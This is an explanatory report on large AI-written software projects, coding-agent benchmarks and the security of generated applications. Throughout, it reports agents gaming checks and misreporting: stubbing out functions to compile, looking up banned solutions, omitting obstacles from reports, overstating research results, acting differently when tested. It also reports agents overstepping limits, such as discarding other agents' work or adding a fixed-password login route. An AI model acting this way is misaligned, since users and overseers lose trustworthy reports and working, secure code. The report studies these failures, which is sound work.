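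Lin did give the agents other feedback. The repository contained the official web standards, the agents compared screenshots of their pages with reference images, and the strict compiler for the language Rust caught many errors. But he deliberately allowed small errors into the shared code. When he had required every commit (a saved change to the repository) to be correct, one typo could stop the whole system because many agents would rush to fix it. After he allowed small errors, the system reached about 1,000 commits an hour, and the error rate stayed low and steady. Lin concluded that such a project needs a separate, cleaned-up version for release.

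Two days after Cursor published FastRender's code, a programmer tried to build it and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly and that the browser had seemingly never worked. The commits are too small a sample to support the second conclusion, since 100 commits are about six minutes' work at the peak rate. But anyone who downloaded the code that day got a program that wouldn't build. Lin replied that the harness sometimes left the code incomplete for a while but did converge, and he added a newer version that fixed the build.

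A week later he demonstrated the browser to Willison in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026). Wikipedia and CNN were slow but usable. JavaScript, which many websites need, didn't work because an agent had switched it off while other agents were still building support for it.

Cursor had said the agents built the browser from scratch, but they had used an existing library for part of the page layout. One agent had also added a finished JavaScript engine instead of waiting for other agents to write the project's own. Lin blamed his instructions, which hadn't said what the agents must write themselves, and for a later run he listed forbidden libraries. He also had to spell out priorities such as speed, because agents asked to implement the web standards had worked in depth on obscure features. Telling agents to create "many tasks" produced only a few, but asking for 20 to 100 worked.

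Once a run had started, Lin could only stop it, so the week-long run proceeded without human help. But before that run, he had changed the harness and the instructions many times.

A million lines is also not a good measure of what the agents achieved. Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla software engineer, says in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* that the browser is badly bloated, though he finds it impressive that it works at all. Two other browser projects, Ladybird and Servo, do much more in about a million lines each. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that the programmer who couldn't get FastRender to build then guided a single Codex agent for three days and got a simple browser of 20,000 lines. By then FastRender had about 1.6 million, 80 times as many. The two browsers don't have the same features, and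 Cursor mainly wanted to test its harness, but the small browser suggests that much of FastRender's code wasn't needed to display a basic page.

### A product with nothing to copy

OpenAI's team had no earlier program to imitate and no ready-made tests. According to ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code*, it was building a desktop application that included a data-analysis agent. The team started in August 2025 with an empty repository and a few templates, and Codex had to write every line. Five months later, the agents had produced about 1,500 merged pull requests, and hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, though nobody built a second version to compare.

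Here people divided up the work. An engineer described a task, and an agent wrote the code, reviewed it and asked other agents to review it until they had no more objections. ZenML says that no one on the team reviewed the code, while Lopopolo says only that human review was optional.

Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools. The engineers had Codex build what was missing, including a way to run a separate copy of the application for each change. An agent could click through its copy, take screenshots, and search its logs and timings. It could then check for itself whether the application met a requirement such as "starts in under 800 milliseconds".

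The team's first instruction file was long. It went out of date and left less room in the context window for the task, so the team replaced it with a list of about 100 lines that pointed to more detailed documents. Automatic checks enforced the program's design by limiting which parts could depend on which others, and their error messages included instructions the agent could use to fix the violation.

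Poor code still spread, because agents copied whatever patterns they found in the repository. For a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Later they wrote down their preferences as rules, and agents now search for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over several years, and he warns that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment. His account is harder to check than Carlini's or Lin's, because it doesn't include the code.

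### A million lines of translation

Bun was already a finished program of 535,496 lines, written in Zig. Sumner, its creator, wanted to move it to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that caused Bun's crashes. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. People had designed the program, so the agents' job was to preserve its behaviour.

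Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out rules for turning Zig patterns into Rust. He tested the rules on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. One agent translated each file, and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers started with fresh context windows, without the translator's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. A fourth agent made the corrections.

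About two minutes into the full run, agents began using Git commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and split the agents among four copies of the repository. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the difficult functions with empty ones. He changed the reviewers' instructions, and the agents stopped doing this within hours. Anthropic's guide to such projects (2026) likewise recommends correcting the process that produces a recurring mistake and running that part again, rather than patching the code by hand.

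Bun's test suite contains over a million checks. It is written in a third language, TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without changes. Sumner merged the translation once every test passed, but 19 things that had worked before were broken. One broke because a step the program needed was inside a check in Bun's own code. Zig always runs that kind of check, but Rust leaves it out of the finished program, so the step was left out too. Sumner says the team has fixed all 19. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, which confirms that the new version of Bun is in wide use.

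In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, asks why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the old version should be good enough for a million unreviewed lines. The 19 faults confirm his point that passing the suite shows only limited agreement with the old program. But Sumner had other checks. Rust's compiler rules out whole classes of memory error, except in the roughly 4% of the code marked "unsafe", and Sumner read much of the translation next to the original. Those checks make memory bugs less of a worry than Kelley suggests, but they protect much less against mistakes in the program's logic.

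A program can also be translated without a large test suite. Anthropic's guide describes how Mike Krieger translated a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript by comparing the two versions in seven realistic scenarios. He ran the whole translation three times. After each of the first two attempts, he discarded the output and improved the rules. The guide also recommends running the tests on deliberately broken code to make sure they fail.

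### What "no human wrote the code" means

"Machine-written" here means that people typed little or none of the program itself, not that the agents worked from a single prompt or without human expertise. The compiler's agents had GCC and test suites that people had developed over decades, and Bun's agents had a complete program to translate. The 0% scores on *ProgramBench* suggest that a reference program alone may not be enough.

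Carlini's compiler cost about 20 cents a line and Bun about 16, but these published figures cover only the use of the models, not the human work. Sumner watched the agents' work for most of the 11 days, and Carlini had to know enough about compilers to see how to use GCC to divide up the kernel.

The same phrase could also describe projects with much closer supervision. A developer of the Ladybird browser, quoted by Willison (2026), used Claude Code and Codex to translate part of it into about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. The developer chose what to translate and in what order, and guided the agents with hundreds of small prompts. The new version's output had to be byte-for-byte identical to the old one's.

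## Why can a project look finished when it is not?

Most people judge a new program by starting it and trying its main features. An agent's project usually passes that trial, and the agent usually reports that the work is complete, but the parts nobody tried may still have faults. Bun's Rust version had 19 new faults even after passing its whole test suite.

On well-specified projects, the strongest agents of late 2026 mostly fail on details. Tests miss requirements that nobody wrote down and code that will be hard to change later. Agents also sometimes leave problems out of their reports, or satisfy a check without doing the work it is meant to verify.

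### Near misses

The 306 runs in *Zero2Repo*, where agents built projects from a full specification, ended as follows.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Passed every hidden test | 134 |
| Passed at least 99%, but not all | 23 |
| Passed 95% to 99% | 57 |
| Passed 90% to 95% | 15 |
| Passed 50% to 90% | 23 |
| Passed less than half | 3 |
| Reached the two-hour limit | 28 |
| Stopped without submitting anything | 19 |
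| Ran out of tokens while reasoning | 3 |
| Submitted, but something interrupted the hidden tests | 1 |

Hidden tests gave complete results for 121 of the 172 failures, and in 95 of those the project passed at least 90% of the tests. In one of the closest failures, Claude Opus 5.5's program for detecting patterns in prose passed 387 of 388 tests. Agents in 16 of the 18 configurations submitted a version of that program. One version passed every test, and 14 others passed between 92% and 99.7%. Anyone trying out one of those 14 would probably have thought it worked.

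How much a near miss matters depends on which test failed. The best rebuild of gotree failed one test, and few users would notice the fault. But if the expense tracker failed only the test for 19.99, every monthly total could be wrong. *Zero2Repo* doesn't trace individual failures to their causes.

Seven configurations in the lower half of the ranking account for 49 of the other 51 failures, and one model, Step 5 Preview, accounts for 13. Runs that reach the time limit are easy to recognise, but the 19 that stopped without submitting are more misleading because the agent quit on its own, just as it would after finishing. The folder it leaves may contain most of a program or very little.

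GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 submitted every project. Across their two harnesses, 31 of their submissions failed, but each of these passed more than 92% of its tests, so a failed project from these models looks much like a successful one.

### Why 99% is often not enough

Near misses are so common because small chances of failure add up over many requirements. Suppose a project has 100 requirements and the agent has a 99% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all of them is 0.99^100, or 37%. That chance rises to 90% if the agent has a 99.9% chance of meeting each requirement, and falls to about one in 38,000 if it has a 90% chance.

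More generally, if an agent meets each of *n* requirements with probability *p*, the chance of a flawless project is *p*^*n*. When *p* is close to 1, this is roughly e^(−*n*(1−*p*)), where *n*(1−*p*) is the average number of requirements the agent misses. An average of one miss gives the 37%, and an average of 0.1 gives the 90%. A project with ten times as many requirements therefore needs an error rate ten times lower to have the same chance of being flawless.

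Real requirements are not independent, because many of them rely on the same code. If the expense tracker stores amounts incorrectly, the monthly and category totals will both be wrong, and every test of them will fail. *Zero2Repo* specifies 138 features for 17 projects, or about eight per project, while each project has at least 80 tests. Many of the tests must therefore check different aspects of the same feature.

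The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, failed 14 tests, all in two of the 17 projects. If those failures had landed at random among projects of equal size, only about seven projects would have passed every test, but 15 did. This clustering makes flawless projects more common than the formula predicts, but it also means that a project with one fault is likely to have more.

Differences in difficulty between projects explain some of the clustering, but not all of it. In July 2026, Snorkel AI (2026), a company that supplies training data and benchmarks, reported that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had tied in its ranking of what it calls "tasteful" solutions to programming tasks. Each had solved 33 tasks, but all three solved only 13 of the same tasks, and together they solved 55 different ones. A model's overall score is therefore a poor guide to which projects it will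 get wrong.

The formula also gives every requirement equal weight, while users depend on some far more than others. The sign-up page may be one requirement in a hundred, but if it is broken, a visitor can't reach most of the other 99.

### Requirements that nobody stated

A specification never covers everything a user expects. The prompt for the expense tracker didn't mention backups, what should happen if the computer loses power while saving an entry, or how fast the totals should appear after ten years of daily use. If the tracker were a website, users might also expect it to work with a blind person's screen reader and to keep working with a thousand visitors at once. An agent can ignore all of these expectations and still pass every test based on the prompt.

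The hidden tests in *ProgramBench* check a program's output but not its speed or its use of memory and disk space. The paper acknowledges that a rebuilt program could match the original's behaviour and still be orders of magnitude slower. Among the large projects, Carlini's compiler produced slow programs, and Lin's browser was slow on Wikipedia.

Tests can also miss behaviour that the documentation does describe. In a sample of 100 *ProgramBench* projects, the hidden tests ran an average of 79.7% of the original program's lines, compared with 56.8% for the tests that came with the projects. A fault in the remaining lines can't make a test fail. Those lines often handle rare events, such as a full disk or a damaged file, because these are hard to reproduce.

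None of the whole-project benchmarks described so far reports a score for accessibility, behaviour under heavy load or recovery of lost data, so it's unclear how often agents neglect them. Security is better measured. In *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, Compagna (2026) reports 82.1% for working code but only 34.1% for secure code, a gap about as wide as the previous model's.

A prompt may leave out a requirement because the project doesn't need it. A tracker for one person doesn't need to serve a thousand visitors, and preparing for that would complicate it for no benefit. The agent can't tell from a one-sentence prompt whether the user is building a private tool or starting a business, and it generally makes the same program for both.

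### Code that works but is hard to change

People who never open the code may not find out how it is organised until they ask for a change. The programs that agents rebuilt in *ProgramBench* had a very different structure from the originals. Among the versions that passed at least 75% of the tests, 60% consisted of one to three code files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically wrote 44 functions where the original had 182, and its functions were about one and a half times as long. GPT-5.4 wrote nine where the original had 88. In almost 40% of its runs, it never changed a file after creating it, so it never reorganised its code.

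A few long functions may be fine in a small program that nobody will extend. Some of the difference is also because the rebuilt programs did less than the originals. What happens when the user wants another feature matters more.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making agents extend their own work. The benchmark has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight stages, with 196 stages in total. At each stage the agent receives a new specification and the code from the previous stage, but no record of the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose how to structure the code. The agent cannot see the tests.

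In one problem, an agent has to build a tool that searches source code. In the first stage, the tool only has to search Python files for exact text and simple patterns. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, and the third adds searches based on the grammar of the code. The tool must later make automatic corrections and handle Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific rules throughout its first version will have to rewrite much of it in the second stage and again in the fifth.

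The researchers measured structure in two ways. The first, which they call erosion, is based on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. Each additional "if" adds one. They give every function a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10. A function's mass is its complexity times the square root of its line count. Suppose a program has ten functions, each with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines. Each has a mass of 3 × 4 = 12, for a total of 120. Another function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines adds 20 × 10 = 200, so erosion is 200/320, or 0.63. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

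Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity rose in about the same share. The average number of highly complex functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because the agent wrote seven nearly identical pieces of code for seven command-line options instead of writing one and reusing it.

In another example from the search tool, Orlanski shows a five-line function that would pass each search rule to the right code and would never need to change when someone added a rule. GPT-5.2-Codex wrote a 140-line function for the same job. Orlanski also says that Claude Opus 4.6 tends to copy and paste code, while GPT-5.3 Codex adds too many layers of abstraction, but both end up with a few enormous functions.

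The researchers applied the same measures to 473 Python repositories on GitHub, which ranged from hobby projects to major frameworks. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the repositories. Verbosity averaged 0.44 in the agents' code and 0.19 in the repositories, and only 18 repositories were more verbose than the average agent program. Erosion also grew five times as fast in the agents' code, measured per stage for agents and per sampled commit for people. This is less convincing than the difference in overall levels, because a stage adds a whole feature and a commit may change only a few lines.

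It is less clear that poor structure caused the agents to fail. The share of runs passing the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows, fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, but the later features may also have been harder to build. In a separate experiment, the researchers told agents which bad habits to avoid. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the average for the GitHub repositories, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Tidier code did not produce more working features over three to eight stages. It might over several years, or when a person has to read the code, but the experiment didn't test either.

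*SlopCodeBench* also provides what may be the best measure of software that looks finished but isn't. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the paper, passed the core tests at 66.8% of stages but passed all the tests for the new features at only 28.1%. At almost 39% of stages, therefore, the main features worked but something less obvious did not. The 14.8% figure is lower still because it counts only stages where everything from earlier stages also works, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail.

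### Reports that leave things out

Users who don't read the code rely heavily on the agent's final message. The message for the expense tracker was accurate but didn't mention the agent's guesses. Other final messages omit problems that the agent clearly encountered.

In November 2026, OpenAI tested whether its new models report obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two of the tests, both models more often failed to mention such obstacles than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this failure "blocker deception". Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's summary, which describes the two models as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests (tests for unwanted behaviour).

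An omission like this can do more harm than an ordinary bug. Suppose a user asks for a program that imports bank statements, and the agent can't find the sample statement it was told to use. It might invent a plausible format and build the program around that. If the agent reports that the file is missing, the user can quickly supply it. Otherwise, the user gets a program that works on the invented statements but may fail on real ones.

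The problem can also spread within a team of agents, because the main agent can't report an obstacle that a subagent left out of its conclusions. Lin required the worker agents building his browser to report their doubts, but that works only if they comply.

Agents also overstate what they have achieved. In October 2026, Epoch AI described an experiment in which two models tried to invent a method of training AI as good as a recent one developed by people. After thousands of dollars' worth of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%, but both models' write-ups made the results sound better than they were. Success is harder to recognise in research like this than in most software projects. Still, a manager who read only the write-ups would have been misled, and checking them required expertise and more experiments.

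### Passing the check without doing the job

An agent can also pass a test without doing the work the test is meant to check. In one *ProgramBench* experiment, agents had internet access but were explicitly told not to cheat. Nine language models then reviewed each run, and a majority vote determined whether the agent had cheated.

The reviewers flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tasks, 21% of Opus 4.6's, 20% of Gemini 3 Flash's, and only 1% of GPT-5 mini's. Most of the flagged runs involved looking up the original program's source code. The rates are rough because the reviewers disagreed with each other on 40% to 57% of tasks for the three models with the highest rates. GPT-5 mini's low rate may not reflect greater honesty, since it typically made only about 15 calls per task in the main experiment and so attempted little of any kind.

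The agents had been told not to look for existing solutions. A company might give that instruction because it needs code it can own and sell. If the agent copies someone else's work anyway, the program may run perfectly and pass every test, but the company could be breaking a licence without knowing it. Without such an instruction, a developer who finds a free library that does the job should usually use it, and a user who wants a working program may be glad if the agent does the same.

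Other shortcuts leave the program incomplete. The empty functions that some agents wrote during the Bun translation compiled, as requested, but the program would not have worked wherever it needed them. Lattner saw a milder version of this problem in the C compiler, which he thought was designed partly to pass its test suites.

An agent's own tests can make an unfinished project look finished, even when the agent takes no shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the hidden tests for *ProgramBench*. Without a quality check, a dummy program that did none of the required work passed 18.5% of them on average. *ProgramBench* reduced this to 3.7% by automatically flagging weak tests and having the agent revise them. Sonnet 4.5 had nothing to gain from writing easy tests. An agent that tests its own project may write equally weak ones, so passing them all is little evidence that the project works unless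 someone knows what the tests require.

### Do these failures shrink with each model?

For stated requirements, the evidence mostly supports the view that the next model will fix these problems. *ProgramBench* reported 0% results in May 2026. Within a week, Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's authors, announced that GPT-5.5 had fully rebuilt the first program at two different effort settings, using C in one attempt and Python in the other.

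*Zero2Repo* shows progress between two DeepSeek models run in the same harness. The older model, V4 Pro, solved two of the 17 tasks, and three of its runs never got a complete verdict. The newer one, V4.1 Flash, solved seven at less than a twentieth of the cost, and all its runs got a complete verdict. Six of the older model's 15 failures were near misses, compared with seven of the newer model's ten, so a larger share of the newer model's failures would have been hard for a user to spot.

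Agents do worse when they have to extend their own code. In November 2026, the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* included newer models than the paper did.

| Model and effort setting | Core tests passed | All tests for the new features passed | Gap in points | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, high | 65.8% | 20.9% | 45 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 74.0% | 29.6% | 44 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
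| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 71.9% | 27.6% | 44 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 66.8% | 28.1% | 39 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 66.3% | 29.1% | 37 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 69.4% | 31.6% | 38 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GitHub repositories | | | | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The newer models passed more of the tests, but the gap between the first two columns barely changed. That gap is the share of stages at which the core features worked but something else did not. To a user who tries only the main features, Opus 5.5's work is about as likely to look finished when it isn't as Opus 4.7's. The models also still rarely get everything right, including the features from earlier stages. GPT-5.5 did so at 29 of the 196 stages, and GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting did so at 32.

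Verbosity has clearly improved. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra's code was less redundant than that of the average GitHub repository. Erosion depends more on effort than on model generation. Opus 5.5 at medium effort was not much better than Opus 4.7, and GPT-6 Astra was worse than GPT-5.5 at both settings. Raising Opus 5.5 from medium to extra high effort made its code much tidier, but the code passed slightly fewer tests and the cost per stage rose from about $1 to $4. These comparisons assume that the newer models received the same plain instructions as the older ones, since the wording alone can change erosion considerably.

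GPT-6.2 Astra's reporting was worse than GPT-6 Astra's, at least on the two tests of obstacles. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that similar test scores from such a model are a bad sign, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its reports could be worse in everyday use than in tests.

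*ProgramBench* ran its internet experiment only once, so there is no comparable series of figures for gaming the check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is his assessment, not a measurement, though he says most of the feedback on the model has been negative. Progress on the omitted obstacles doesn't have to wait for a new model, since OpenAI says that instructions it added to Codex substantially reduce them.

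## How secure is code that nobody has read?

Generated code often works but is still open to attack. In September 2026, researchers tested agents on tasks where a programmer had once made a security mistake. The best agents wrote working code more than 80% of the time, but only about a third of their solutions also withstood attack. Another group audited 200 generated web applications already online and found exploitable flaws in 182 of them.

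### An invoice that anyone can open

Suppose someone asks an agent for a web application that shows customers their invoices. A customer logs in, clicks on an invoice and gets a page whose address ends in "/invoices/1041". The server takes the number from the address, finds that invoice in the database and sends it back. The agent's tests create a customer with an invoice, log in as that customer and check that the right amount appears. They also check that a visitor who hasn't logged in gets an error, and all the tests pass.

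A customer can read somebody else's invoice by changing the invoice number in a request from 1041 to 1042 if the server checks that the visitor is a customer but not that the invoice belongs to that customer. Adding one condition to the database query fixes this. A test for it needs two customers, one of whom requests the other's invoice, and people rarely write that test unless they have already thought of the attack.

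Functional tests check that software does what it should, but they can miss what it must prevent, because a prompt seldom lists that. For example, an application might let a customer open someone else's invoice by changing the invoice number. Ordinary use wouldn't reveal this fault for years, because honest customers open only their own invoices. An attacker, however, can write a short script that tries every number and exposes every invoice in an afternoon.

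Security specialists call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, and programmers were making the mistake long before coding agents existed. SC Media's *Vatican's 'Click to Pray' app leaks personal data of hundreds of thousands* (July 2026) described a prayer app that let anyone with a browser get names and email addresses from more than 700,000 accounts. The article does not link the flaw to generated code.

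### Working code and secure code

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) present SusVibes, a benchmark that measures function and security separately. They collected 186 features from open-source Python projects. Each feature had contained a vulnerability that a programmer introduced and somebody later repaired. They removed each feature from the version before the repair and asked agents to write it again from a description that didn't mention the vulnerability. The project's ordinary tests checked whether the new feature worked, and tests based on the repair checked whether the old attack still succeeded.

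Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the most working code. In a harness called SWE-agent, it produced a working feature for 57.0% of the tasks but a working and secure one for only 11.8%, so almost four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. In one task it had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its version replied immediately if an account had no usable password, while the secure version takes about the same time in every case. An attacker could work out which usernames exist by timing the replies.

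Endor Labs, which sells security products, runs an extended version with 200 tasks from 108 projects. Compagna published these results in September 2026. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model and harness | Working | Working and secure | Share of working code that is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
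| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |

Newer models are clearly better at writing code that both works and is secure. In February, Endor Labs listed Claude Sonnet 4 at only 7.8% on this measure. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 is weak evidence that one is better than the other, because each ran once per task and Endor Labs estimates the uncertainty at two to three percentage points.

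The evaluators excluded from the scores any solution they judged to be a copy of the known fix, which an agent might find in the project's history or on the web, or remember. They removed 38 such solutions for Opus 5, 17 for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. Codex's sandbox blocks most of the easy ways to look up a fix, so these counts depend partly on the harness.

Endor Labs has a commercial reason to publicise insecure code, but academic researchers have found similar problems. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in seven programming languages. For each vulnerability, the agent has to write a missing function in one task, a whole file in another, and a source tree, typically a few thousand lines long, in the third. Six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only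 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score for secure code.

Larger tasks did not produce less secure results. GPT-5.6 Sol did best when it rebuilt a source tree, with nearly a third of its solutions both working and secure. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in old code tends to follow the surrounding structure and so recreates the original flaw, while an agent that designs the whole module has more freedom to avoid it.

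Every task behind these percentages concerns code with a known security problem, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult ones, so the results don't mean that three quarters of all generated code is vulnerable. On a different set of 48 tasks, *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that 86.7% of the solutions from Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code worked and were secure. That model is newer than Fable 5, but such a large jump probably has more to do with the tasks.

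### The flaws agents leave in

Wu and colleagues found that agents were much better at defences that are part of writing good code than at those that depend on knowing what the owner wants to protect. Their results, averaged over the six agents, include these six kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | A defence against it | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | Check that data fits in the space reserved for it | 34.3% |
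| Unsafe file paths | Stop an uploaded archive from writing outside its folder | 24.3% |
| Injection | Keep a visitor's text from running as a command | 23.9% |
| Access control | Check that the invoice belongs to the visitor | 18.3% |
| Server-side request forgery | Refuse to fetch pages from the company's internal network | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Leave private details out of a reply | 0.7% |

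Careful work can still produce a dangerous program. In one task, Kimi K3 had to write a Java service that imports uploaded YAML files. It wrote 207 lines, compiled the project and ran 33 checks of its own, fixing a problem with damaged archives along the way. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi K3 had used the YAML library's default loader, which lets an uploaded file determine what kinds of objects the server creates, and attackers can exploit that. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe loader from the same library.

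Applications already online have many of the same weaknesses. For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 open-source applications made with Claude Code or Lovable, in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. They audited a random sample of 200 publicly accessible web applications and found 1,186 vulnerabilities, about two thirds of which they rated high or critical. Broken access control, the category that includes the invoice flaw, was the most common and affected 64% of the applications.

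More than half of the vulnerabilities broke a security rule the user had not mentioned, such as checking a visitor's input. Others came from work the agent had left unfinished. One login page let people in without checking a password, with a comment in the code to add the check later. In another application, the agent put a key check on new parts of the server but left 11 older parts unprotected. A third agent got around a login error by adding a second login route with a fixed password.

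The sample covers only open-source projects from two tools, so private business applications may be more or less secure. But two people confirmed that each flaw was exploitable, which makes these results more reliable than those of an ordinary automatic scan.

### Does it help to ask for secure code?

An instruction to write secure code usually helps, but how much it helps varies widely. The first figure in each pair in the table is the score without that instruction.

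| Study and model | Added instruction | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | The type of weakness to avoid | 57.0% → 55.4% | 11.8% → 15.1% |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | One sentence asking for secure code | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3.8-Max | The same sentence | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% |
| Wu and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro | The same sentence | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |
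| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | A request for secure as well as working code | 94.2% → 88.8% | 86.7% → 87.9% |

Zhao and colleagues had already given their agents a general reminder about security, so their figures show only the benefit of a more specific hint. Endor Labs also tells agents to follow security best practices, so GPT-6 Astra had a reminder when it achieved 34.1%.

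To test several other instructions, Deng and colleagues took 70 of the vulnerabilities they had found, restored each project to its state before the mistake, and asked GPT-5.6 Terra for the same feature again. With a short, plain prompt, the flaw came back in 25.7% of the runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production cut this to 11.0%, and a reusable set of security instructions had almost the same effect. Asking the agent to review its own changes barely helped. A detailed technical prompt raised the rate to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally and used its own judgement less.

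Across all versions of this experiment, the flaw returned in 434 runs, and in 90 of them the agent had explicitly recognised the risk. It often added a warning or a recommendation instead of fixing the problem, which is little help to a user who never opens the code.

A general reminder did almost nothing to prevent information exposure or server-side request forgery. Stating the rule itself, for example that customers may see only their own invoices, is more promising because the agent can test it like any other requirement. None of these experiments tried this, so its effect is unknown.

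### Applications that exposed their users' data

Several of the best-documented data exposures involve Supabase, a hosted database that many generated applications use. In a common setup, the visitor's browser contacts the database directly, using a key that anyone can read in the page's code. Row-level security rules, which the developer must write for each table, determine which records someone can access with that key. If a table has no rules, a visitor with the key may be able to read all of it. The website can still look correct, because its pages request only the current user's records.

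Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed its data this way in early 2026. Its founder said he hadn't written any of the code. *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the whole database. The database contained 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents, and a stranger could have taken over any agent's account.

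The hosted builder Lovable has had similar problems on a larger scale. The official vulnerability record, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), covers sites generated up to April 2025 whose database tables outsiders could read or change without logging in. Lovable disputes the record, saying that each customer is responsible for protecting their application's data. Customers may have agreed to this, but many chose the tool because they can't program, and they are unlikely to know that database access rules exist.

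The problem persisted in late 2026. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) describes an analysis that the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field carried out with the newspaper Handelsblatt. The firm found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database records to visitors who had not logged in. Many of those records may have been public on purpose, such as a shop's list of products. The 7,403 projects (21% of those examined) that sent records containing email addresses are a better indication of the problem, though some of these records may also have been meant for the public. One forum exposed more than 80,000 profiles.

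An application's settings can also expose data, even if its code is secure. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (May 2026) reported that the security firm Red Access had found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. About 5,000 contained sensitive company data. Some of the tools made new applications public unless the user changed a setting. ProPakistani's *Thousands of AI-Made Apps are Leaking Personal Data Online* (2026), citing Wired, gives a different count from the same research. It says more than 5,000 applications lacked proper protection and about 40% of those exposed sensitive data. That would be roughly 2,000 applications instead of 5,000, so the scale is uncertain.

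Safer defaults can prevent this kind of mistake without any improvement in the models. Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps* notes that on October 30, 2026, Supabase stopped making new tables available through this route by default. Existing tables keep their old settings. The choice of web framework, the ready-made foundation for a site, matters for similar reasons. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had both agents build the same application without specifying its security settings, then ran 33 attacks on the results. They concluded that the scores depended mostly on the framework.

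### Packages that don't exist, and packages nobody updates

An agent usually installs a dependency by name, and language models sometimes invent plausible package names. An attacker can register one of these names, upload malicious code under it and wait for somebody to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

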